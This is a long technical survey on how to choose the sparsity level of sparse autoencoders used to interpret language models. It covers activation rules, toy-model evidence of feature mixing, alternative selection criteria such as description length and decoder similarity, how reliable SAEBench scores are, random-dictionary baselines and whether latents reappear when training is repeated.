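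The inference is weak because we would also expect a smooth curve if features differ in strength and frequency. The most important features reduce the error most, and the gains shrink gradually as weaker ones are added, whether or not a definite set of features exists. A knee can also appear at the wrong sparsity, as in the two-feature example below.

### How an L1 penalty shrinks the latents

An L1 penalty also biases the values of the latents. Suppose that an activation contains one feature with strength m, and that the dictionary has a direction of length one that matches it exactly. The latent's value z then minimises

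(m − z)² + λz, with z ≥ 0.

This is the same problem as for a single lasso weight, so soft thresholding gives a feature of strength m the value z = m − λ/2, or zero if m is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 3 gets a value of 2.5, and one of strength 0.4 gets zero. As *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes, SAEs with an L1 penalty therefore systematically understate how strongly features are present.

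Shrinkage adds to the reconstruction error even when every direction is correct. Each active latent contributes λ²/4, so ten perpendicular features of strength 1 have a total error of 0.1 at λ = 0.2 and 2.5 at λ = 1. Weakening the penalty may therefore lower the error only by reducing shrinkage, without improving the dictionary.

The penalty can also change which directions the SAE learns. If two perpendicular features of strength 1 occur together, separate latents have a total penalty of 2λ before shrinkage. A single latent along their normalised sum reconstructs the pair just as well with a value of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. An SAE with a spare latent can therefore lower its objective by using it for the combination. In the comments on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a blog post about toy SAEs, its writer reports that SAEs with more latents than true features do learn such combinations,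 such as a "red triangle" latent alongside "red" and "triangle".

### Budgets and thresholds in place of a penalty

Several newer designs avoid most of this shrinkage by changing the activation function, which turns the encoder's raw scores into the latents' values.

- TopK keeps the k largest scores for each input and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest scores across a whole batch, k per input on average, so complex inputs can use more latents than simple ones. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so that the result for one input does not depend on the others in its batch.
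- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. It sets scores below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

Suppose that four latents have scores of 5, 4, 3 and 0.5 on input A and 2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on input B. The rules keep these values:

| Rule | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| L1 shrinkage with λ = 2 | 4, 3, 2 | 1 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 5, 4 | 2, 0.3 |
| BatchTopK with k = 2 | 5, 4, 3 | 2 |
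| JumpReLU with thresholds of 1 | 5, 4, 3 | 2 |

TopK drops a strong latent from A and keeps a weak one for B because each input must use two latents. BatchTopK and JumpReLU give the same result here, but the researcher sets k directly in BatchTopK, whereas JumpReLU learns its thresholds under a penalty with a multiplier λ. In one version of JumpReLU, the penalty for a latent with value z and a direction of length one is tanh(cz). With c = 4, this is 0.38 at z = 0.1, 0.999 at z = 1 and almost the same at z = 10. Summed over latents, the penalty is roughly the number of active latents, and it puts almost no pressure on strong ones to shrink.

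*ClasSAE* (2026) compares these designs at a target L0 of about 380. JumpReLU explained 98.6% of the variance in the activations, BatchTopK 97.3%, TopK 97.0% and the standard SAE 89.9%. Shrinkage may account for much of the standard SAE's shortfall, although its L0 was also slightly lower, at 346. The researchers could make this comparison only because they fixed the target in advance.

Someone still has to choose k, or the λ that controls the thresholds. Makhzani and Frey (2014) introduced the TopK rule in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* and found that the choice of k affected accuracy on a later classification task. They trained autoencoders with 1,000 hidden units on images of handwritten digits, then fitted a classifier to the hidden values. It misclassified 2.10% of digits with k = 10, 1.35% with k = 25 and 1.54% with k = 40. On photographs of toys, with 4,000 hidden units, the best of three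 values was k = 150. Classification error can therefore identify a best k, but measuring it requires labels, and the best k for classifying digits may not be the best for separating the features of a language model.

*ClasSAE* also tested Top-AFA, which sets the number of latents automatically. Its L0 was about 1,184, three times the target for the other designs, yet it explained 99.1% of the variance, only half a point more than JumpReLU. AFA adds latents until their combined length is close to that of the input. This assumes that the true features are nearly perpendicular, and the count will be wrong if they aren't.

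Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, describe the choice of k as an unsolved problem. They use sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold from the scores and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold set for each input so that the remaining values sum to one. Their SAE used 24 latents per image on average. When they retrained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with k = 24 instead of 32, classification of food photographs from selected latents improved in eight of ten comparisons.

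Two values of k are too few to show that 24 is the best. The number of latents that sparsemax keeps also depends on the scale of the scores. With three latents, it keeps all of them if the scores are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, but only the first if they are 5, 4 and 3. Training sets this scale by minimising reconstruction error alone, so the method uses no separate evidence about how many features are present.

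### Two features, one latent

A small example shows how held-out error can support the wrong dictionary. Let **f**₁ and **f**₂ be perpendicular features of length one, each with strength 1 when present. The first occurs alone in 40% of activations, the second alone in 30%, and both occur together in the other 30%. An activation therefore contains 1.3 features on average, which is the true L0.

This comparison uses two dictionaries, each with the best non-negative values for its latents. The true dictionary contains **f**₁ and **f**₂, and the mixed one contains **f**₁ and the normalised sum (**f**₁ + **f**₂)/√2.

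| Activation | Share of data | True dictionary, one latent | Mixed dictionary, one latent | True dictionary, two latents | Mixed dictionary, two latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature alone | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both features | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second feature alone | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average error | | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

With one latent allowed, the true dictionary omits one feature whenever both features occur. The mixed dictionary reconstructs the pair exactly and makes errors only when the second feature occurs alone. It then uses the sum direction with a value of 1/√2, which leaves an error of one half. Allowing a second latent does not reduce this error, because doing so would require subtracting **f**₁, and latents cannot be negative.

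More held-out data would only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion. With 10,000 held-out activations, the standard errors of the two averages are below 0.005, so the difference of 0.15 is too large to be sampling error. Moving the mixed dictionary's second direction from 45° to 58° away from **f**₁ would lower the error further, to about 0.115, with the same budget.

In this example, the error curve has a knee at one latent, where the dictionary with the lowest error is wrong. The error is 1.3 with no latents, at best 0.115 with one, and zero with two.

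If the budget is too generous, wrong dictionaries can also reach zero error, and held-out error cannot distinguish them from the true one. When the limit applies to the average number of latents per activation, as in BatchTopK, only the true dictionary has zero error at an average of 1.3. But if every activation may use two latents, a dictionary with both directions tilted outwards by 10° (110° apart) also has zero error. All three kinds of activation still lie between the two directions, so non-negative values can reproduce them. Many other tilts also give zero error.

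### Toy models with a known answer

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) showed the same effects in trained SAEs. They generated activations from known features, so they could compare each latent's direction with the true feature directions. Most of their experiments used BatchTopK, which can also have a fractional L0.

The smallest model had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2, and the first had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. An SAE trained at L0 = 2 recovered all five. The researchers then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it at L0 = 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the first feature. A poor starting point therefore cannot explain the failure.

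When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlations negative, the latents acquired a negative component of the first feature. They suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might likewise include a negative component of "Harry Potter", because the two seldom occur together. With no correlation, the latents did not mix features at L0 = 1.8. With the original correlations and an L0 below 1.7, the latents became so distorted that they could hardly be matched to features.

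A larger model had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The most common feature was about seven times as likely to occur as the rarest. An SAE with the correct L0 recovered every feature. At L0 = 5, every latent was affected, especially those for common features. At L0 = 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures of features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built a correct SAE directly from the true features and limited it to L0 = 5. Its mean squared error on 100,000 generated activations was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE trained at that L0. The correct SAE generally had the higher error when L0 was below 11. On the standard plot of error against L0, it would therefore look worse than the trained SAE, and a researcher would reject it. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* reports a similar result for 20 features with a true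 L0 of 5. When L0 was limited to 4, the correct SAE had an error of 0.53 and the trained one 0.42.

The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data. Such an SAE can represent at most the 25 most common features, of which 7.6 are present on average. The latents were cleanest near L0 = 7.6, but even there they contained some of the features that had no latent of their own, so tuning L0 does not correct a dictionary that is too small.

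An SAE may fail to recover the true features even when its L0 and dictionary size are both correct. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 present in each input on average, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which train nested dictionaries of several sizes together) explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data. The features in this test overlap far more than those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, which are perpendicular or nearly so, and are therefore probably much harder to separate.

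Methods can also rank differently on reconstruction and recovery. On synthetic data in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Matryoshka SAEs did best on measures of latent quality, while Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction.

### Why a tight budget rewards mixing

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support their experiments with two theorems. The first covers two perpendicular features and an SAE with two latents, only one of which may be active at a time. If the features ever occur together, the dictionary with the lowest expected error mixes them. The second extends part of this result to any number of features. If some activations contain more features than the number of latents allowed to be active, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so some small change to it reduces the error.

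To see why, take a latent i that matches its feature exactly and tilt it slightly towards another feature j, so that its direction becomes

(**f**ᵢ + ε**f**ⱼ) / √(1 + ε²).

Let mᵢ and mⱼ be the strengths of the two features. When both are present but the budget excludes latent j, the error from these two features changes from mⱼ² to

(mⱼ − εmᵢ)² / (1 + ε²) ≈ mⱼ² − 2εmᵢmⱼ.

The tilted latent reconstructs part of the missing feature, which reduces the error. Tilting also adds error when feature j is absent or has its own latent active, but this increase is proportional to ε². For a small enough tilt, the reduction is always larger than the increase.

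With both strengths equal to 1 and ε = 0.1, the tilt reduces the error by 0.198 each time the budget excludes feature j and increases it by 0.0099 each time feature i occurs without j. The tilt therefore lowers the average error even if feature i occurs without j almost 20 times as often as the budget excludes j. A smaller tilt would lower the average error even if exclusions were rarer still.

The theorems assume perpendicular features, an encoder that uses the same directions as the decoder, and no offsets, whereas trained SAEs generally have offsets and a separate encoder. The second theorem also assumes that strengths vary continuously, so that ties between latents have zero probability. The theory does not match every detail of the experiments. The formula predicts positive mixing whenever the budget excludes a feature that is present, because both strengths are positive. But in the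 five-feature experiments, uncorrelated features did not mix at L0 = 1.8, and negatively correlated features mixed with a negative sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that the tilt reverses for negatively correlated features, but their proof does not show this.

Offsets may explain the difference. An offset can add the average contribution of the excluded features to every reconstruction, so the latents capture only the variation around that average. The sign of the correlation would then determine the sign of the mixing. This explanation is untested, but the experiments do not depend on it.

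### Starting too sparse or too dense

Correcting L0 during training works only if it started too high. In the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed L0 gradually over the first 25,000 training steps and then held it at the correct value of 11 for another 5,000. An SAE that started at L0 = 20 recovered the true features, but one that started at L0 = 2 still had many wrong latents at the end.

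They suggest that the mixed latents learned when L0 is too low form a local minimum, because training at that L0 favours them over the correct ones. When L0 is too high, many dictionaries reconstruct the data well, so training does not push as strongly towards a particular wrong one. Makhzani and Frey had already recommended starting with a large k for another reason. If k is small at the start, the same few hidden units are always selected and the rest are never trained, so they lowered k from 100 to 15 over the first half of training. A researcher who is unsure of the right L0 therefore has good reason to start high and lower it.

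The blog post instead describes an SAE trained on a weighted sum of two reconstruction errors, one calculated with too few latents and one with too many. With a suitable weight, the SAE recovered all 20 features without using the correct number of latents. However, the writer found that weight by comparing the latents with the known features, which is impossible for a real network.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a more useful clue with JumpReLU. When they varied its λ on the 50-feature data, L0 stayed near the true value of 11 over a wide range of penalties. Such a plateau can be found without knowing the features, unlike the weight in the blog post. However, the evidence comes from L0, not the reconstruction error, and they observed it in a toy model where all the features were perpendicular to each other. They also propose a measure based on the similarity between decoder directions and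 test it on language models.

### When there may be no true L0

All these experiments assume that an activation is a sum of fixed directions and that a definite number of them are present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they did not study features that break the first assumption. If either assumption fails in a real network, a budget can still be too small to describe an activation well, but there may be no single correct value.

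Suppose a network represents the days of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle. A dictionary with one direction for each day reconstructs every point exactly with one active latent. A dictionary with four directions (right, left, up and down) also reconstructs every point exactly, usually with two. The first dictionary is sparser, but the second uses fewer directions and shows that the days form a cycle. The correct L0 depends on whether the researcher wants to describe the days or the circle.

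It is similarly unclear how many features a network uses for concepts at different levels of detail. A photograph of a Labrador also shows a dog and an animal, and a network might represent these as three features or as one. If the network has no fixed level of detail, the smooth curves that Cunningham and colleagues found would fit their interpretation, and L0 would be more a choice about how much detail to show than an unknown quantity to estimate.

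Real activations may also contain a long tail of weak features. The blog post's writer told a reader that, even in a network with almost infinitely many features, hopefully only a small number are active for any given input. If many are active, every practical budget is below the true L0 and some mixing of features is unavoidable.

How much this matters depends on how strong the omitted features are. Suppose a latent's feature always has strength 1, and the budget excludes a second feature in 30% of the activations containing the first. In the model without offsets, the direction with the lowest error tilts by about 20° if the second feature is equally strong, but by less than 2° if it is a tenth as strong. One weak omission is therefore almost harmless, but a hundred, each in a different perpendicular direction, would together tilt the latent by roughly 17°. An SAE with a budget of 50 latents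 may leave out many more than that.

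## Criteria used in place of reconstruction error

Held-out reconstruction error cannot determine how many latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should be active, so researchers have proposed other measurements. Some need only the SAE and its activations, while others need labelled text or a second language model. All depend on assumptions about what a good dictionary looks like, and a dictionary of random directions scores surprisingly well on several of these measurements.

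### Description length

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes choosing the SAE that gives the shortest messages when activations are sent to a receiver who already has the SAE's decoder. For each activation, the sender transmits only the active latents, and the receiver rebuilds the activation from them. Ramírez and Sapiro applied the same idea to sparse coding and dictionary learning in signal processing in 2012.

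If the dictionary has D latents, it takes log₂ D bits to say which one is active, because each bit halves the number of candidates. The latent's value takes another B bits, where B depends on the precision. With L0 active latents, a message therefore needs at most about

L0(B + log₂ D) bits.

A cleverer code could be shorter, since the order of the latents does not matter and common latents could have shorter names. With 7 bits per value, the bound gives these figures for GPT-2, a language model with 768 neurons in the layer concerned:

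| Code | Active entries | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every neuron's value | 768 | None | 768 × 7 = 5,376 |
| A published SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for the last code, which is 7 × 1,999, so they seem to have multiplied two terms that their formula adds. When the terms are added, the SAE still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin. They acknowledge that the comparison also favours the SAE because it explains only 93% of the variance, whereas the other two codes are exact.

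The bound leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder. For the SAE in the table, sending the decoder at 7 bits per weight adds a negligible 0.3 or so bits per token when spread over 500 million tokens. But the omission is decisive for very large dictionaries. According to the bound, halving L0 would be worthwhile even if it required a dictionary of nearly 80 billion latents, but sending that decoder would add about 860,000 bits per token.

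The full selection procedure replaces the bound with a more exact calculation:

1. Choose the largest reconstruction error to accept.
2. Train SAEs with different dictionary sizes and L0, and keep those that reach this error.
3. Round the latents' values as coarsely as the error limit allows.
4. For each latent, compute the entropy −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the frequency of each rounded value. This is the average number of bits per activation in an ideal code for that latent.
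5. Add up the entropies and choose the SAE with the lowest total.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compared the description lengths of SAEs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. All the SAEs had a test error of about 0.015. Description length was lowest at an intermediate L0, where the latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share. Sparser SAEs with larger dictionaries had latents resembling whole digits, and denser ones had latents resembling small fragments. The result is encouraging because strokes are a sensible way to divide up a digit. But the researchers judged the latents by eye, on data whose natural parts are obvious, and nobody can make the same check on a language model.

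Description length can also differ from sparsity in what it favours. Suppose that two features each occur in 10% of activations. One dictionary has a latent for each feature, and the other adds a third latent for the pair, so that only one latent is ever active at a time. Counting only the bits that say which latents are active, the two dictionaries compare as follows:

| How often both features occur | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
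|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The third latent always lowers L0, but it shortens the code only when the features are strongly correlated. Description length therefore discourages needless combinations, although it can still favour a combined latent when the network stores the two features separately. It does so because the method codes each latent on its own. A code that accounted for the correlation would need 0.68 bits with either dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues defend separate coding by arguing that people can only interpret latents that make sense individually, a reason based on the reader's needs rather than on how the network works.

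Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method compares only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, so researchers cannot use it to choose L0 for a dictionary of a given size, because lowering L0 at a fixed size raises the error. They can choose only between combinations of size and L0, and the result may change with the error they accept in step 1.

One alternative is to measure the total length of a message that encodes the error, the coefficients and the dictionary. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) trains a dictionary by minimising the squared error, plus λ₁ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, plus the sum of each dictionary entry's largest absolute coefficient. It interprets these terms as the lengths of the three parts of the message. An entry adds nothing to the last term only if no example uses it, so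 the term discourages large dictionaries. Researchers can use the total to compare SAEs with different errors, but they still have to choose λ₁, which determines how much extra error is acceptable for a sparser code.

### Similarity between decoder directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a criterion that uses only the decoder. In their toy models, the wrong L0 caused latents to mix features. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions become more alike, so the criterion is the average similarity over all pairs:

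c = 2 / (h(h − 1)) × Σᵢ<ⱼ |cos(**d**ᵢ, **d**ⱼ)|,

where h is the number of latents and **d**ᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. The researcher trains SAEs at several values of L0 and looks for the lowest c.

Suppose the true features are perpendicular and latent i contains a component γᵢ of some shared feature. The cosine between latents i and j is then γᵢγⱼ. If every latent has a component of 0.3, c is 0.09, whereas a correct dictionary has c = 0. The criterion can distinguish dictionaries that have the same reconstruction error. In the earlier two-feature example, the true dictionary and one with directions 110° apart both had zero error when two latents were allowed, but their similarities were 0 and 0.34.

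In the toy model with 50 features, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed close to the true L0 when the researchers represented the features in only 40 dimensions, which made them overlap. When the SAEs had only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, the L0 that gave the cleanest latents. JumpReLU SAEs also had their minimum at 11, and their L0 tended to settle near that value.

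Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs on language models, using 32,768 latents, 500 million tokens and many values of L0. They compared c with the accuracy of sparse probes on the 113 datasets described earlier. In Llama-3.2-1b, c had a clear minimum. In layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, c rose steeply at low L0 but was almost flat over a long range above that, and its minimum was somewhere in the flat range. In both models, the elbow where c begins to climb as L0 falls was at an L0 of about 200, which was also where the probes performed best.

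This agreement is useful evidence because the probe scores depend on labels and c does not. However, the rule changed between the two settings. The best L0 was at the minimum in the toy models but at the elbow in the language models, and the researcher has to locate the elbow by eye.

In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, c was lowest at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. At high L0, c rose much less for JumpReLU, and its probe scores fell less. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU's separate thresholds for each latent can stay near the right values even when the penalty is too weak, whereas with BatchTopK's single threshold the same L0 may be too high for some latents and too low for others. If an L0 of 200 to 250 is right for this layer, most published SAEs are too sparse, since most of those they found had an L0 below 100.

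Because some curves have broad minima, they consider c better at ruling out L0 values that are clearly wrong, especially low ones, than at finding the exact optimum. Its correlation with probe performance is also imperfect, particularly at high L0. They recommend using c alongside other tests where labels exist, and see the strongest case for it in fields such as biology and chemistry, where labelled benchmarks may be unavailable. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training by following c, which worked in toy models but needed a lot of tuning in language models.

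A low c does not by itself indicate a good dictionary. The useless dictionary that copies the positive and negative parts of each neuron scores almost perfectly. With Gemma-2-2b's 2,304 neurons, each direction is opposite to one other and perpendicular to the rest, which gives c ≈ 0.0002, while random directions in the same space average about 0.017. Severe mixing can also have little effect on c if it involves few latents. If 1% of latents share a component of 0.5, only one pair in 10,000 is affected, and c rises by about 0.000025. A correct dictionary may also have a higher c, because related features may really have similar directions. The criterion therefore makes most sense for comparing SAEs of the same design and size, trained on the same activations.

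### SAEBench and its disagreements

Researchers can instead measure how well the latents work in particular tasks. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combine eight measures:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How much of the language model's predictive ability remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automatic explanation | Whether a written description of a latent predicts which texts activate it |
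| Sparse probing | Whether a probe can detect a known concept from one, two or five latents |
| Feature absorption | Whether a general latent fails to respond because a more specific one has taken over its role |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, but not others, such as its language |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology but keeps other knowledge |
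| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing latents for one concept, such as gender, corrects a biased probe for another, such as profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing one class's latents harms that class's probe more than the others |

Absorption is a direct result of encouraging sparsity. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with latents for both concepts would use two latents for each pig. It can reduce L0 by adding the mammal direction to the pig latent and leaving the mammal latent inactive on pigs. The mammal latent then activates only on other mammals, which makes the representation sparser but the latent harder to interpret.

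Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with L0 between 20 and 1,000. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of L0. Their reconstruction was slightly worse, so a researcher who selected by reconstruction would have rejected them. The other newer designs, most of them meant to improve reconstruction, were often hard to tell apart. Because many scores depend strongly on sparsity, Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing designs across L0 values from 20 to 200 instead of at a single value.

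They also found that the best sparsity varied with the task. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in an online summary also called *SAEBench*, first concluded that no single configuration was ideal. In a 2025 update they reported that RAVEL scores generally rise with L0, but suggested that a large Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50 to 150 might do well across many tasks. For BatchTopK SAEs in the same layer of Gemma-2-2b, decoder similarity suggested an L0 of 200 or more. The SAEs differ in design and size, so both recommendations may be right, but neither works as a general rule.

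Standard ReLU SAEs appeared to have little absorption in the first version, but in the second, after improvements to their training, they had the most of any design. Karvonen and colleagues believe the early SAEs looked good because many of their latents were dead, meaning they never became active.

### How reliable the scores are

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the scores in SAEBench, which he had helped to develop. He first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The last column below gives the smallest difference between two single runs that would be statistically reliable at the 95% level:

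| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automatic explanation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For the last measure, one SAE would need almost twice the average score of another before a single run of each could separate them.

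Scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both fell during training when the tests removed 500 latents, so an untrained SAE would look better than a trained one. On synthetic data with known features, spurious correlation removal scores were negatively correlated with the recovery of those features when the test removed many latents. Chanin advises against using either measure to evaluate SAEs.

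The remaining scores can separate very different SAEs but have trouble with similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three random seeds each. Rankings of these variants by different measures had an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for a more varied set of SAEs. On nine of the scores, a different variant won with each seed. If a researcher trains each variant once and picks the one with the highest score, the choice therefore depends mostly on the random seed.

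Reconstruction error distinguished the SAEs better than any other measure, but it can give the wrong dictionary a clearly better score. Of the other measures, Chanin found sparse probing on 113 datasets the most reliable. It differs from the original probing test mainly in using far more datasets and in choosing the strength of the probe's L1 penalty by cross-validation. Chanin's audit does not separate the effects of these two changes.

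### Tuning an unsupervised method with labels

SAEs appeal to researchers partly because they might reveal concepts that nobody thought to label. Choosing L0 by probe accuracy gives up some of this advantage. With one latent per concept, a score on 113 datasets depends on at most 113 latents, or less than 0.2% of a dictionary of 65,000. The best L0 for those concepts may be wrong for others, especially rare ones that no dataset covers.

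A researcher with labels can also train an ordinary probe on the activations. In the comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, such probes usually did at least as well as probes on SAE latents, so the reason for using an SAE has to be some benefit that the benchmark does not measure. If researchers choose L0 by its benchmark score, that score is also subject to selection bias, which they can reduce by tuning on some concepts and reporting results on others. This tests whether the chosen L0 works for new labelled concepts, but not whether it works for concepts without labels.

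### Automatic explanation scores

Automatic explanation scores a latent without needing a list of concepts. A language model reads texts that strongly activate the latent and writes a short description of what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict which texts in a new set activate the latent, and the score is the share of correct predictions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a test set of 50 texts that activate the latent and 50 random texts that do not, so guessing would score about 0.5.

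The test is easy because the non-activating texts are random. Suppose that 1% of texts are in French and that a latent responds to half of them, with no obvious pattern. The description "French text" fits all 50 activating texts, and only about one in 200 of the non-activating texts is in French. The expected score is above 0.99, although the description is wrong about half of all French texts. Absorption can leave gaps of this kind. For example, a latent for words starting with S may fail to activate on an arbitrary 5% of them, and random test texts will seldom include one of those words. A harder test would use non-activating texts that fit the description.

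The score also covers only the latents a dictionary has, so a dictionary that misses most of the network's features can still have a high average if its latents are easy to describe. Karvonen and colleagues note that automatic explanation often distinguishes poorly between SAE designs, even though Chanin found it fairly repeatable.

### What a random dictionary can achieve

The synthetic experiments in *Sanity Checks* described earlier included a version with realistic frequencies, in which a few features were common and most were rare. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. They could explain that much variance with so few features because the most common 9% account for nearly 60% of all occurrences. TopK recovered 43% of the features, compared with nearly all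 of them when they were equally common.

For real activations, where the true features are unknown, the study trained SAEs with part of the network held at or near random values. A useful criterion should give these much lower scores than a fully trained SAE. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b:

| Version | Explained variance | Probe accuracy, one latent | RAVEL score |
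|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept close to random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder fixed at random weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The study drew the fixed decoder's directions to match the spread of real activations, so the decoder contains some information about the data. When the directions were drawn uniformly instead, explained variance fell to 0.43. On automatic explanation, the SAE with a decoder close to random scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

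The conclusion in *Sanity Checks* that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. The paper's main comparison takes the best baseline separately for each measure, and no single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on every measure. In the paper's significance tests, the trained SAE had higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, higher probe accuracy in 21 and a higher RAVEL score in 20. With only three seeds per version, the other comparisons do not show that the baselines and trained SAEs are equal.

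Some of the RAVEL comparisons are also uninformative. In layer 19 of Gemma-2-2b and in Llama-3-8B, every version, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The RAVEL score averages how well an edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves other facts, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5.

The decoder described as close to random can still change considerably during training. Its directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a perpendicular component of up to 0.6. A latent can therefore have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature it has learned, far more than a random direction would have. The study also tried a minimum cosine of 0.95, which limits that component to about 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but probe accuracy was still 0.64 and the RAVEL score 0.68. Even training that changes the directions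 this little can achieve most of the scores of a full SAE.

TopK did well on synthetic data but had no clear advantage on real activations, where partly random versions of it were also competitive. The study suggests that its success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simplified data. But if partly random versions score well, the scores cannot show whether the trained TopK SAE found the true features. TopK also came closest to the true features on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. At k = 20, the average cosine between each true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.32 for BatchTopK.

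Another test is to randomise the language model instead of the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a randomly initialised Pythia model generally scored much lower than those trained on the real one, except on targeted probe perturbation. The scores therefore reflect what the language model has learned. But much of that information is present in the activations, and a large set of partly random latents can extract some of it, because among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any common concept fairly well.

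The criteria that use no labels can have the same problem. The bound on description length depends only on L0, the precision and the dictionary size, so it is about 3,700 bits for every SAE in the table. A random dictionary does worse on this criterion only because it must also meet the limit on reconstruction error. Decoder similarity does not penalise a random dictionary, since random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

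*Sanity Checks* recommends training these baselines on the same data as any new SAE design and reporting the gap on each measure. The same comparison would help in choosing L0. For fully trained BatchTopK SAEs, the RAVEL score stayed between about 0.72 and 0.74 at an L0 of 160 or more, while the version with a decoder close to random reached 0.78 at an L0 of 320. A score that rises with L0 is therefore a weak reason to choose a less sparse SAE unless the gap over the random baselines also grows.

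## Do learned dictionaries come back when training is repeated?

A dictionary of random directions can score well on several benchmarks, but it would fail a retraining test, because a second random dictionary would share almost no directions with it. If a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) twice on the same activations, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights, latents that track real features of the network should appear both times. In practice, many latents appear in only one of the two runs. The share that appears in both depends on the SAE's sparsity and on how the researcher defines a match.

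### Matching two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one run need not correspond to latent 12 in another. Researchers usually pair latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. One-to-one matching gives each latent its own partner, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Many-to-one matching pairs each latent with the most similar one in the other dictionary, so several latents can share a partner.

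Suppose latent A1 has cosines of 0.95 and 0.10 with latents B1 and B2 from another run, and A2 has cosines of 0.80 and 0.20 with the same two latents. Many-to-one matching assigns both A1 and A2 to B1. One-to-one matching assigns A1 to B1 and A2 to B2, so A2's match has a cosine of 0.20.

Most studies count a match if the cosine is at least 0.7. This is far above chance, because in 768 dimensions the closest of 16,384 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.14 with a given direction. But the standard is still loose, since it allows an angle of up to 45.6°. A latent that points along the sum of two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for either.

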